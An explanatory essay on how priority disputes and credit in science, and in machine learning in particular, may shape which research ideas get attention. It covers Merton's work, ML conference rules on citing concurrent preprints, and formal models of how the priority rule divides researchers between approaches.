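# How credit and priority disputes affect which AI research ideas get attention

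## What priority, credit and rediscovery mean

Priority is the credit for being the first to make a discovery. Scientists have argued over it for centuries. Researchers in machine learning, the field behind most of today's artificial intelligence, argue over it too, because they often publish findings that someone else published earlier, sometimes decades earlier. These disputes may matter to people other than the claimants if the credit each claimant receives changes what the field works on next.

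The standard example from outside AI is calculus. Isaac Newton developed it in the 1660s but left his work unpublished. Gottfried Leibniz developed his own version in the 1670s and published it in 1684. The priority rule is the custom of giving most or all of the credit for a discovery to whoever made it first. Under this rule only one of them could be the inventor, and their supporters spent years accusing each other of theft. Historians now treat calculus as a multiple discovery, meaning that two or more people made the same finding independently, at about the same time or years apart. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, defines the term in much the same way and uses it to portray discovery as the product of a community in constant exchange.

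A rediscovery is a multiple discovery in which the later finder did not know of, or did not use, the earlier work. Renaming means presenting a known idea under a new term, so that readers and searches miss the older work. Both happened in 1994, when the journal *Diabetes Care* published Mary Tai's method for estimating the area under a blood-sugar curve, which she called "Tai's model". It was the trapezoidal rule of introductory calculus. Medical researchers have since cited the paper hundreds of times, so the method had uptake, meaning that other researchers used, extended or tested it. Tai got the credit, although the rule had been known long before. Credit and uptake are different, and it is hard throughout to tell how far one depends on the other.

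### Why scientists fight over being first

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic explanation of priority disputes in his 1957 paper *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*, which traced them to the rules of science as an institution. Scientists must produce original results and then give them away by publishing. They keep only the recognition for having found them, so a scientist who loses priority loses the only property the work brings. Merton did not think vanity could account for the disputes, since modest people also fought them and bystanders with nothing to gain joined in.

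Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, traced several habits to this reward system, including secrecy early in a project and a steady flow of premature papers that stake a claim. But science also prizes humility, so scientists who have absorbed both values want credit and are embarrassed to want it. As a rule of thumb, Merton suggested that when a biographer says a great scientist cared nothing for priority, the book will probably describe a priority battle soon afterwards. For example, William Halsted's biographer called the surgeon "indifferent to matters of priority", but about twenty pages later includes a letter in which Halsted claims to have anticipated all of a rival's work on cocaine anaesthesia by five or six years.

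Merton picked these anecdotes to make a point, so we can't infer from them how typical such behaviour is. But they make it plausible that scientists care enough about credit to change how they work. If scientists didn't, disputes over credit would be unlikely to affect research.

### Are multiples common, and are they really the same discovery?

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. It includes sunspots, which four observers reported in 1611, and the telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both claimed in 1876. Ogburn took such cases as evidence that existing knowledge does much to determine what people invent, and that individual ability matters less than most people suppose.

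Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, went much further and argued that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples. On this view, a special explanation is needed only for the "singleton", the discovery that only one person ever made. Merton drew partly on historical cases such as the chemist Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings remained unknown after his death and were made again by other people, as the essay *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts. He also argued from how scientists behave, and the historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among the more plausible of Merton's arguments. Scientists who hurry to publish evidently believe that someone else is close behind. Once a result is out, their rivals drop the problem, so many apparent singletons would have been multiples if the winner had not published first.

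This reasoning can explain away almost any counterexample, since a discovery that nobody repeated can be counted as one that somebody would have repeated. Merton himself called it an "apparently incorrigible hypothesis", as quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014).

The main objection to such lists is that the discoveries they treat as the same may in fact be different. Ogburn and Thomas credited the conservation of energy to five people. The historian Thomas Kuhn, in a passage that Whitty also quotes, denied that they had all discovered one thing. He saw a "rapid and often disorderly emergence" of experimental and conceptual pieces, from which the theory soon took shape. Ogburn and Thomas knew of the problem. They listed Kant's and Laplace's accounts of how the solar system formed together, but noted that Laplace's had more scientific detail. They left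 out the circulation of the blood because the contributions of Cesalpino and Harvey differed too widely.

Rediscoveries match only approximately, even in mathematics, which Whitty hoped would be tidier because one can compare single theorems instead of whole theories. Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow both get credit for a founding result of complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, yet Whitty describes Levin's version only as "roughly equivalent" to Cook's. The management scholar Michaël Bikard, writing about pairs of near-identical papers for INSEAD Knowledge, found that some of these "paper twins" were more alike than others. In a credit dispute, the earlier author can therefore point to the core that the two versions share, while the later author can point to everything the earlier version lacked.

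Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to get past hand-made lists with citation data on some 40 million journal articles. They used a measure called the disruption index,

$$D = \frac{N_i - N_j}{N_i + N_j + N_k}$$

where $N_i$ counts later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, $N_j$ those that cite both, and $N_k$ those that cite only the references. A high score means that later authors stopped citing what the paper had built on. Li and colleagues took 12,564 highly cited papers with high scores and grouped together those that had displaced the same predecessor, treating each group as a multiple discovery. If every scientist had the same small, independent chance of hitting on a given discovery, the sizes of these groups would follow a Poisson distribution, in which large groups are very rare. Merton's mathematical model assumed as much. Li and colleagues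 found a long tail instead, with a few discoveries drawing far more finders than the model allows, and they found it again in three other collections, one of them Merton's own 264 cases. They conclude that Merton had the mathematics wrong and the main thesis right.

The second half of that conclusion is too strong. Two papers can displace the same predecessor in later reference lists without containing the same idea. In one of the study's examples, Li and colleagues count Franklin and Gosling's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA as independent of Watson and Crick's, although Watson and Crick had seen and used Franklin's X-ray data. An index made of citations also measures whom later authors credited, and only indirectly whose idea they used.

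Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of discoveries made independently by more than one person or team shows that they occur, but not how often. Measuring the rate requires a count of all discoveries, including those made only once. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics comes closer to measuring it. 63% said another team had beaten them to publication at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said this had already happened to their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through their project, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5%. Clancy finds similar rates of 2% to 3% in some later studies and much lower ones in others.

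Clancy then asks what such rates would imply if a scientist dropped a project. If the chance that somebody else publishes the result is a constant 3% each year, the chance that nobody does so in twenty years is 0.97 to the twentieth power, or 54%. With a yearly chance of 2%, it is 67%. For an idea that many people can see is important, the yearly chance may be closer to 10%, which would lower the figure to 12%. Clancy admits that the yearly chance may not be constant, but the arithmetic still suggests a limit to Merton's thesis. Ideas that look important in advance probably have several potential discoverers, but few people are looking for ideas whose importance becomes clear only later. If one finder of such an idea gives up or goes unheard, the next may take decades to arrive.

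### How credit goes astray

Credit often misses the first discoverer even when nobody disputes the facts. Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) drew on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little, especially for joint papers and for discoveries that several people make independently. Merton named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more. One physicist recalled that early on, a famous colleague would get the credit for something they had both worked out. Later the physicist was the famous one, and suspected receiving credit for other people's ideas. The term now also describes the tendency of already recognized papers to receive a disproportionate share of further recognition.

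Merton thought that this injustice might help scientists decide what to read. They read very little of what their colleagues publish (one study he cites found that a chemist read about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals), and a famous name helps them choose. One laureate described the resulting dilemma over whether to sign a student's paper, which may go unread without the laureate's name but earns the student too little credit with it. The bias that misdirects credit could therefore also help findings spread. Merton offered this as a hypothesis and acknowledged that the evidence for it was tangential. Surveys had shown that physicists with more prestigious prizes were better known to other physicists (a visibility score of 85 for Nobel laureates, against 72 for other members of the US National Academy of Sciences), but these scores described whole careers, while the hypothesis concerns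 single papers.

In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed a related law, that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. He credited the law to Merton. It is partly a joke, but mathematics has many examples. Whitty mentions Wedderburn's Little Theorem, which Leonard Dickson proved slightly earlier and better, and Cauchy's theorem on groups, part of which Évariste Galois had found before Cauchy. Mathematicians use both theorems every day, and would probably use them the same way under other names.

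An idea can also become so familiar that people stop citing its source, which Merton called obliteration by incorporation. Hardly any engineer cites Leibniz when taking a derivative, for example. This makes it harder to measure uptake by counting citations, because a paper whose ideas everyone uses can have as few citations as one that everyone has forgotten.

### What a dispute could change

Merton argued in a 1963 paper that many published findings go unnoticed and have to be rediscovered before anyone builds on them. Repetition is therefore useful, because each new version gives the idea another chance to reach people who can use it. Priority disputes also repeat ideas, in a way that attracts attention.

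A priority dispute might have any of three effects. First, it might change only who gets credit. For example, renaming Wedderburn's theorem after Dickson would change textbooks without affecting research.

A priority dispute might send readers to neglected work. Gregor Mendel's experiments on heredity, published in 1866, had little influence until 1900, when three botanists reported similar results. One of them, Carl Correns, read a paper by another, Hugo de Vries, and then put Mendel's name in the title of his own. Correns had just lost priority to de Vries and may have preferred to give it to Mendel, who was dead, than to a living rival. Whatever his motive, geneticists went back and read Mendel.

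A dispute might also steer researchers towards an idea or away from it. After the calculus dispute, British mathematicians kept Newton's notation for about a century, while mathematicians on the Continent built on Leibniz's more convenient one. Historians have often blamed the quarrel for Britain's falling behind. This effect matters most because it changes which problems people work on and what tools they use.

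Judging the effect of each dispute means estimating how much uptake the idea would have had if nobody had disputed the credit. Three botanists already had Mendel's ratios in 1900, so genetics would very likely have taken off without the old paper. British mathematics might have stagnated for other reasons. Whitty reports a case from algebra in which Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott proved a theorem in 1979, and most of it later turned out to be in a book that Camille Jordan had published in 1870. The mathematician Peter Cameron explains that nobody had pursued Jordan's result because it was not of much use until a much larger classification of groups came within reach. A campaign for Jordan's priority in 1920 would therefore presumably not have increased its uptake.

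Clancy collects evidence that promising problems attract more competing teams. These problems also attract more attention afterwards, so we should expect fiercely disputed ideas to be widely adopted even if the disputes have no effect on adoption.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the counterfactual. The rules of machine learning conferences and journals establish which earlier work authors must acknowledge, but not whether readers then do anything with it. Formal models of the priority rule can show how credit would steer researchers if they responded to it as the model assumes. Case histories (the invention of deep learning, double descent, adversarial examples, mechanistic interpretability and the Navier–Stokes dispute of 2026) give the order of events, but each happened only once, so there is no undisputed version to compare it with. Citation data cover thousands of papers and can reveal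 which older work authors credit, but they miss work that is no longer cited because of obliteration by incorporation. Natural experiments, in which two teams finish nearly the same work and chance largely decides who publishes first, come closest to isolating the value of priority itself. In a controlled experiment on language models that choose citations, a researcher can change one feature of a paper and hold everything else fixed, but scientists may choose differently from the models.

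## What machine learning venues require authors to cite

Machine learning researchers usually claim priority by posting a preprint, a paper made public before or without peer review. Most preprints go to arXiv, a free repository that dates every version and keeps the old ones. The researchers then submit the paper to a conference, since conferences matter more than journals in this field, and wait months for a decision. The three largest general conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) gives the "date-stamp of a public preprint" as one reason for allowing preprints.

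A submission to NeurIPS stays confidential during review, so outsiders can't use it to tell when the authors had their idea. ICLR posts submissions publicly on OpenReview, and authors cannot delete them after the deadline, so even a rejected paper leaves a dated public record.

Some claims are never published at a conference. AI companies announce results on their own blogs, and many AI safety researchers publish first on two forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. These posts are dated too, but reviewers may not expect other authors to have cited them.

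### How recent is too recent?

Concurrent work is work so recent that a venue does not require authors to compare their own with it. The table gives the 2026 rules of the three general conferences and the standing policy of the language processing conferences run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

| Venue | What counts as concurrent | Should authors cite it anyway? | Older preprints that nobody has reviewed |
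|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Online after 1 March, about two months before the May deadline | Yes | Same as published papers |
| ICML | Public for less than two months at the deadline | Welcome but not required | Depends on the custom of the subfield |
| ICLR | Published at a peer-reviewed venue in the last two months | Encouraged, if the authors know of it | No comparison required, whatever their age |
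| ACL | Public for less than three months at the deadline | Yes, as far as feasible | Authors should cite them, but reviewers forgive omissions |

ACL authors should mention a paper that came out last month, but they do not have to run extra experiments to compare their work with it. NeurIPS authors should cite and discuss such a paper and also compare results with it where feasible, although an unfavourable comparison will not generally get their submission rejected. ICML does not require authors to discuss concurrent papers at all. ICLR is the most lenient towards authors who overlook preprints, since its reviewers cannot reject a submission for lacking a comparison with a paper that exists only on arXiv, even a widely read one.

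The exemptions are narrower if the authors used the recent work. NeurIPS counts any paper that influenced a submission as prior work, however new it is, and ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* requires authors to cite publications that significantly influenced them. ACL tells reviewers to disregard concurrent papers when judging novelty, unless there is evidence that those papers influenced the submission.

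ICML and ICLR both cut their windows to two months for 2026, and neither explained why in its reviewer instructions. ICML may have been following ICLR, since it said it had adopted its four-month window for 2025 from ICLR and a smaller conference, AISTATS. ICLR's *Frequently Asked Questions* for 2025 also gave four months, although the dates in its example (papers published from 1 July, for a deadline of 1 October) add up to three.

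ICML now treats an author's other submissions to the same conference as prior work, and requires those on related topics to cite and discuss each other. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues say the rule is aimed at "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme, a problem they think generative AI has made worse.

### Two teams, ten weeks apart

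Suppose Team A posts a new method on arXiv on 19 November 2025. Team B, working independently, posts the same method ten weeks later, on 28 January 2026, the day of the ICML deadline. Both teams submit their papers to ICML, and no other venue has reviewed either paper.

ICML's two-month window starts on 28 November, so Team A's preprint is nine days too old to count as concurrent. Team B should discuss it, unless the area chair (the senior reviewer handling the submission) decides that researchers in the subfield don't expect this for unreviewed papers. Team A doesn't have to discuss Team B's paper. Under the previous year's four-month rule, Team B wouldn't have had to discuss Team A's either.

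At an ACL conference with the same deadline, Team A's preprint would fall inside the three-month window. Team B could skip the detailed comparison but should still cite the preprint. If Team B missed the preprint, a reviewer should point it out without lowering the paper's score.

ICLR's 2026 deadline was 24 September 2025, so the equivalent date for Team A's preprint is 16 July. Team B would not have to compare its work with the preprint, because it was only on arXiv. If a peer-reviewed venue had published Team A's paper that day, Team B would have had to make the comparison, because the paper would have come out eight days too early for the exemption.

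Suppose both teams skip ICML and submit to NeurIPS 2026 instead. Both preprints were online before 1 March, so each counts as prior work for the other. Team A has to cite a paper that appeared ten weeks after its own, because the venues count back from the deadline and not from the first paper. The area chair then has to judge what the dates mean for novelty. The rules determine which papers authors must cite, but authors and readers still have to decide who was first.

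### Preprints and anonymous review

All four venues use double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. Authors can claim an idea by posting a preprint under their own names, but this can also reveal their identity to reviewers. ACL tried to limit such disclosure in 2018 with an anonymity period. From one month before the deadline until the decision, authors could not post or update a preprint under their own names. The ban on updates was meant to stop "flag planting", in which authors post a placeholder early and fill it in later.

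*The Double Bind* (Pranav, Storks and Lauscher, 2026) describes why ACL dropped this restriction for papers due in February 2024. Critics said the policy hurt early-career researchers, who could not promote their work and might see a rival post something similar while their own paper was under embargo. ACL still cautions authors against publicizing a submission too much. ACL Rolling Review, which organizes reviewing for the ACL conferences, now offers authors who stay anonymous special awards and priority in borderline decisions.

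NeurIPS and ICLR also let authors post preprints under their own names. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to look for these preprints and warns that advertising them aggressively may break its rules.

After the ACL change, many more authors posted early. Pranav and colleagues checked 46,923 papers from ACL venues and found that the share with a preprint online during review rose from 19.9% in 2023 to 47.8% in 2025. In 2025 the share was 52.2% for the fifty institutions that publish most and 35.8% for those ranked below 250th. One graduate student told them that well-resourced groups could work around the old policy more easily because they could finish a paper a month before the deadline.

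Reviewers also gave papers from the top fifty institutions higher scores when they knew who an author was (3.47 versus 3.21 on a five-point scale), but their scores for papers from other institutions did not differ significantly. This looks like the Matthew effect, but it may partly reflect quality, since a group's best papers may also be its best known. The data cover only accepted papers, so they can't show whether recognizing an author affects acceptance.

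In the same study's survey of 75 researchers, 40% worried that other people's preprints would overshadow their own work. In areas such as machine translation and low-resource languages, 54% said that others' preprints got more attention than their own published papers, compared with 30% in a group of areas that included safety and alignment. The sample is small and these are only impressions. But if they are accurate, posting a preprint early brings more readers as well as an earlier date for claiming priority, and researchers who can't post early are at a disadvantage on both counts.

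### Old papers, other vocabularies and forum posts

The windows excuse authors only for missing recent work. A relevant paper from 1970 counts as prior work at all of these venues, but someone has to notice that it is missing. ICML tells reviewers that citing all related work is difficult and often unnecessary, and that some omissions are minor. On its 2025 review form, it asked reviewers for essential works that the authors had missed, and gave an algorithm published the year before as the example. A reviewer who knows only the last few years of a subfield will not notice that an older paper is missing. Studies of citation age can show how far back authors themselves look.

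Reviewers have more trouble catching an old idea when it has a new name. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers who doubt a paper's novelty to name the earlier work, and NeurIPS also asks for references. This protects authors from vague complaints, but it leaves little to put in the review when a reviewer suspects that statisticians solved the problem decades ago and can't find the paper because it uses different terms. The reviewers of "Tai's model" would presumably have recognized it as the trapezoidal rule if they had worked in numerical analysis.

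None of the four venues mentions forum posts in its citation rules, so their status depends on each rule's wording. ACL has the broadest rule, which asks authors to cite all relevant earlier research, regardless of its date or form. ICML's rule on concurrent research covers "works that have been made public", which could include a post. NeurIPS's rule refers to "papers", and it is unclear whether a long technical post is one. ICLR's 2026 rule does not require authors to compare their work with a post, because posts are not peer-reviewed.

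Authors may cite blog posts, and often do. Many papers credit the logit lens, a technique for reading a language model's intermediate predictions, to a 2020 LessWrong post by a pseudonymous writer. ICLR has a track for blog posts, but contributors may not use it to advertise their past publications, so it is a poor way to claim credit for old ideas.

Authors who knowingly build on a forum post should therefore credit it, at least at ICML and ACL. Those who have never seen the post will rarely be penalized for leaving it out, and reviewers usually can't tell whether an author had seen it. This matters for AI safety because much of the field's early work appeared on forums. The original poster can better protect their claim to the idea by also putting it on arXiv, although ICLR doesn't require authors to compare their work even with arXiv papers.

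### What happens when a citation is missing

Remedies for missing citations work best before publication. ACL reviewers can point authors to work they missed, which the authors can then discuss in the final version. While ICLR's public discussion is open, anyone with an account can comment under their own name, and the authors can revise the paper. Reviewers, authors and other readers of the page can all see a comment that identifies overlooked earlier work.

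Authors have fewer ways to add a missing reference later. NeurIPS allows minor changes for a short period after the conference. ICML lets authors retract an accepted paper after the deadline for final versions, which is far too drastic for one missing reference. The ACL Anthology, the archive of ACL papers, accepts errata and revised versions. Authors can also update their arXiv preprint at any time, which is often the easiest fix, but somebody has to persuade them to do it.

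NeurIPS can reject all of a plagiarist's papers under review and inform the author's employer, but these penalties don't fit a rediscovery, because its authors copied nothing. NeurIPS also treats references invented by a language model as a breach of its code of conduct, while an honest omission is normally just a weakness in the paper. None of the conferences covered here requires authors who learn of a predecessor years later to say so. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, a party to many priority disputes, has proposed an honour code that would require this.

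Researchers have few formal remedies when a paper overlooks their work, so they can do little except write to its authors or complain in public. Some of the field's priority disputes probably start this way.

### Should the rules be stricter?

The best argument for lenient rules is that nobody can read everything. Submission volume is so high that ICLR now caps each author at 20 submissions. Leniency also protects teams that work on the same problem at the same time. If a rival's preprint posted a week before the deadline could get a paper rejected, months of sound work would be lost, along with an independent check on the result. Teams would also have more reason to rush, whereas a concurrency window gives them time to finish their experiments properly.

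The argument against lenient rules is that they reward authors for not looking for related work. ICLR encourages authors to cite recent work "if they are aware of it", and ACL excuses them for not knowing about some unpublished work, so a careful search can only add to what they have to discuss. The rules also do little to slow the race to post first, because the first team still gets the earliest date and perhaps most of the readers. In the survey by Pranav and colleagues, more than half of the respondents thought that research on language processing was moving too fast.

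Reviewers may also ask for more than the rules require. One respondent complained that reviewers expect authors to comment on every new arXiv paper, which ACL's policy does not require.

Venues could avoid much of the conflict by treating citation and comparison as separate duties, as ACL already does. Waiving experimental comparisons with recent papers makes sense because a fair comparison can take weeks of work and computing time. But citing a known paper takes only a sentence, so there seems to be little reason for ICML to excuse authors from doing it.

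Searching the literature is also getting easier. ACL Rolling Review lets authors use AI search assistants to find related work, and a tool that searches by meaning can find an old idea under an unfamiliar name. Nobody can read everything, but that is becoming a weaker excuse for not having searched.

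## Theoretical models of rewarding the first discoverer

Citation rules apply when researchers write up their results, but the priority rule may matter much earlier, when they choose what to work on, because they can guess which choices will earn them credit. Philosophers and economists have built mathematical models of this choice. The models can show what would happen if scientists behaved as assumed, and how easily the conclusion fails when an assumption changes. Whether real scientists behave that way has to be tested separately.

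### Why a prize might divide the work

The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes imaginary chemists who want to know the structure of a "very important molecule". They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess at the structure and build physical models. Everyone agrees that the X-ray method gives any one chemist the better chance, so every chemist reasonably uses it. But only model-building would have worked, so the problem remains unsolved.

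Kitcher compares the high-minded community with one whose chemists care only about the prize for finding the structure. He assumes that if a method works, everyone using it is equally likely to win. A chemist's chance of the prize is therefore the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. Once enough chemists are using X-rays, a selfish chemist has a better chance of winning by building models, so the selfish community tries both methods, unlike the high-minded one.

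Kitcher worked this out for methods whose chance of success with $n$ people is $p(1 - e^{-kn})$. Here $p$ is the best chance the method could ever have, and $k$ measures how quickly extra people help. If $N$ chemists choose between two methods, and at most one method can work, the community does best with

$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}$$

people on the first method. Prize-seekers settle near $n^* = p_1N/(p_1 + p_2)$ instead. With 100 chemists, $p_1 = 0.5$, $p_2 = 0.3$ and $k = 0.1$, the best split is 53 to 47, which gives a 79.5% chance of success. Prize-seekers stop moving at 63 to 37, which gives 79.2%. If everyone used the first method, the chance would be 50%.

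Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used this kind of reasoning to explain why science rewards only the first discoverer, even when rivals nearly got there. On this account, the rule serves to allocate researchers. It suits problems where a second success adds little to the first, because rewarding the second discoverer would mostly reward duplicated work.

In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) describe how Strevens compared the priority rule with a scheme called Marge, which rewards scientists for how much they add to their project's chance of success. Both schemes spread scientists across projects, but the priority rule puts more of them on the most promising one, which Strevens argued is closer to the ideal division.

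### Three researchers and two approaches

Suppose three researchers can each take approach A or approach B to the same problem. Each additional researcher on an approach helps, but less than the one before.

| People on the approach | Chance that A succeeds | Chance that B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The two approaches succeed or fail independently of each other. If both succeed, each is equally likely to be first, and the people working on the winning approach split one unit of credit equally.

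If all three choose A, they have a 69% chance of solving the problem, and each expects 0.69 ÷ 3 = 0.23 units of credit. Now one of them switches to B, leaving two on A. The switcher gets all the credit if B succeeds and A fails, and has an even chance of it if both succeed:

$$0.40 \times 0.34 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.40 \times 0.66 = 0.268$$

Switching therefore raises this researcher's expected credit from 0.23 to about 0.27. It also raises the chance of a solution to 79.6%, because the problem now stays unsolved only if both approaches fail, which has a probability of 0.34 × 0.60 = 0.204. The two researchers still on A also gain, since they now expect 0.528 units of credit between them, or 0.264 each.

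Nobody gains by moving again. The researcher on B would drop back to 0.23 by returning to A. If one of the two on A moved to B instead, the B team would expect

$$0.45 \times 0.40 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.45 \times 0.60 = 0.315$$

or about 0.158 each, which is much worse than 0.264. Economists call an arrangement that nobody can improve on alone a Nash equilibrium. The other possible splits are no better for the field:

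| People on A and B | Chance of a solution | Expected credit for each person on A | Expected credit for each person on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 69.0% | 0.230 | – |
| 2 and 1 | 79.6% | 0.264 | 0.268 |
| 1 and 2 | 78.0% | 0.465 | 0.158 |
| 0 and 3 | 48.0% | – | 0.160 |

If the researchers move one at a time, they reach the 2–1 split from any starting point, because someone leaves B whenever it has more than one person.

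This good result depends on B being fairly promising. If one person working on B had only a 20% chance of success, sending one researcher there would still raise the chance of a solution from 69% to 72.8%, but that researcher's expected credit would be only 0.134, so nobody would choose B. Whenever B's chance is between about 9% and 34%, the field would benefit from having someone on B, but nobody who cares only about credit would work on it. The third person on A adds just three percentage points to its chances but gets a third of its credit, so A looks better to each researcher than it is for the field.

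### When everyone stays on the popular approach

Kitcher found a worse problem with methods that need a critical mass of people before they have much chance of succeeding. A lone researcher who switches to such a method gains nothing, so a large community can stay on one method even though a group switching together would do better. Kitcher thought hierarchy might help, because a lab director who switches methods brings their graduate students along.

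Muldoon and Weisberg questioned the assumption that scientists know what all their colleagues are working on. They placed 500 simulated scientists at random on a 35-by-35 surface, where distance stood for how hard it was to communicate, and let each see only colleagues within a certain radius. The scientists chose between two projects with equal rewards and equal maximum chances of success, but one needed more people.

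When every scientist could see all the others, they split between the two projects as Kitcher's and Strevens's models predict. When they could see no farther than 12 units, most chose the easier project, although the best split had most of them on the harder one. When they could see less than 7 units, all of them chose the easier project. A scientist who sees few colleagues on the easier project overestimates how much one more person would add to it.

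The assumption that scientists agree on each project's difficulty mattered less. When Muldoon and Weisberg let beliefs about difficulty vary around the truth, 1% to 7% of the 500 scientists ended up on the wrong project in the first set of runs, and up to nearly 12% did when they made one project even easier. With only 50 scientists, about 17% ended up on the wrong one even when beliefs varied least, and in this case the harder project attracted too many people.

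These simulations rewarded scientists under the Marge scheme. Muldoon and Weisberg argue that the priority rule would make the crowding worse, since it favours the leading project more strongly than Marge does. But their simulated scientists are oddly naive, because they act as if colleagues they can't see don't exist. Muldoon and Weisberg reply that real scientists couldn't account for unseen colleagues very well, since they mostly talk to people working on similar problems and don't know how large their field is. Machine learning researchers can find each other's finished work in preprints and conference programmes, but these don't show projects that others have only recently started.

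In *Herding and the quest for credit*, Strevens (2013) considers several ways the priority rule could leave far too many researchers working on one programme.

### Credit for whoever people hear about first

These models assume that credit goes to the person who was first. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, object that nobody can ensure this. Individual scientists credit whoever they believe was first, usually the person they heard about first, and that person gains prestige when enough scientists credit them.

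For example, Thomas Schelling is famous for a checkerboard model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. James Sakoda had published a more general model in the same journal one issue before Schelling, based on dissertation work from twenty years earlier. But Schelling then wrote a popular book with versions that readers could try on a table, and people began to talk about "Schelling's model".

In 1935, Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics, but almost nobody noticed. John Bell independently found the same flaw in 1964, when physicists already had a theory of the kind von Neumann claimed to have ruled out, and Bell got the credit.

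Rubin and Schneider turned this into a simulation, which they call a credit attribution contest:

1. Two randomly chosen scientists make the same discovery at the same time, and each believes that they are the discoverer.
2. The program picks another scientist at random. This person adopts the opinion of the nearest scientist in the network who already has one, with a random choice if two are equally near.
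3. The program repeats this until everybody has an opinion. If at least two-thirds of the network credit one discoverer, that person gets the prestige. Otherwise the contest is a tie.

The links between scientists represent regular contact, such as asking a colleague whether they know a paper on some topic. Each network starts with four scientists who all know each other. Newcomers then join one at a time and form four links each, with a preference for scientists who already have many. This imitates graduate students seeking out established researchers, and it leaves the earliest members with the most links.

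Rubin and Schneider built 100 such networks of 100 people and ran 1,000 contests on each. The oldest members tended to win, although every scientist was equally likely to make a discovery. The two-thirds threshold is arbitrary, but a threshold of three-fifths gave similar results.

### A contest in a ten-person network

A small invented network shows how this happens. Hana and Piotr make the same discovery on the same day. Hana knows Ali, Bea, Cal, Dee and Eve. Piotr knows only Finn, who also knows Eve and Ivy. Gus knows only Bea. Suppose the other eight people look into the discovery in this order:

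| Person | Nearest people with an opinion | Whom the person credits |
|---|---|---|
| Gus | Hana, two links away | Hana |
| Finn | Piotr, one link away | Piotr |
| Ali | Hana, one link away | Hana |
| Ivy | Finn, one link away | Piotr |
| Eve | Hana and Finn, one link away each | Hana, by a coin toss |
| Cal | Hana, one link away | Hana |
| Dee | Hana, one link away | Hana |
| Bea | Hana and Gus, one link away each | Hana |

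Hana wins seven to three, counting the two discoverers' opinions of themselves. If Eve's coin had landed the other way, the result would have been six to four, which counts as a tie because a win requires two-thirds of the ten people, or at least seven.

A different order could change what Eve, Finn and Ivy think, but Hana, Ali, Bea, Cal, Dee and Gus always credit Hana, so Piotr can never get more than four votes. Over all possible orders, Hana wins 75% of the time and the rest are ties. The quality of the two papers doesn't affect the outcome. All ten people are trying to follow the priority rule, since they credit the person they believe was first.

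### Marginalized groups and fairness

Rubin and Schneider next divided the scientists into an established group and a historically underrepresented one, whose members rarely joined at first and later joined at the same rate as established scientists. The groups had equal ability, and nobody was biased in assigning credit. When a member of each group made the same discovery, the established scientist won 42.3% of the contests, the underrepresented scientist won 16.7%, and 41% were ties.

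This gap might close as older scientists retire, so Rubin and Schneider ran the model over several generations. They also let newcomers choose advisors, meet some of the advisors' contacts and favour their own group to varying degrees when forming links. If the underrepresented group grew to half of the field, its disadvantage soon disappeared and even reversed for a while. If the group levelled off at 10%, the disadvantage ended at about the time it reached its proportional share of the field when scientists only weakly favoured their own group, but could last indefinitely when they strongly did.

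They conclude that the priority rule can put marginalized groups at a structural disadvantage even when nobody discriminates against them in assigning credit. This also undermines Strevens's claim that it is "plainly fair" to reward scientists in proportion to what they contribute to society, because in the model two people make the same contribution and the better-connected one usually gets all the prestige.

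The argument that the priority rule allocates researchers well depends on the credit they actually expect to receive. Strevens could answer that the rule itself is fair and that people apply it with poor information, but that would defend only the rule's fairness.

Rubin and Schneider tested this last point too. They started a community of 100 at the best split between two research programmes, 70 to 30, and let newcomers choose partly by how often people like them had recently won credit in each. The community quickly moved away from that split. But they also dropped Strevens's assumption that the workers on a programme divide a fixed amount of prestige. Dividing the credit is what pushes someone off A in the three-researcher example, so part of the movement may come from dropping that assumption and not from the network.

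### Predictions for machine learning

If Kitcher and Strevens are right, crowding should push ambitious machine learning researchers out of popular approaches and into neglected ones that have a fair chance of working. Long shots will probably still attract too few researchers. So will approaches that need a lot of computing power before they show any results, unless the head of a large lab decides to switch to one.

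Misplaced credit could undo this spreading. Suppose the lone researcher on B expects the famous team on A to get the credit whenever both approaches succeed. The researcher's expected credit falls from 0.268 to 0.136, so it makes sense to go back to A, and the field's chance of a solution drops from 79.6% to 69%. Staying on B makes sense only if the researcher expects to get the credit in at least 36% of the cases where both approaches succeed. The underrepresented scientists in Rubin and Schneider's network won outright only half that often. A priority dispute could therefore affect research if it changed what outsiders expect. One public correction might persuade a few of them that an unfashionable idea is worth the risk, while a string of failed complaints might discourage them from trying one.

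Rubin and Schneider's network also implies that when a well-known lab and an obscure one publish the same idea, the well-known lab will usually get the credit. This is consistent with the survey of language processing researchers, in which many respondents worried that other people's preprints would overshadow their own work.

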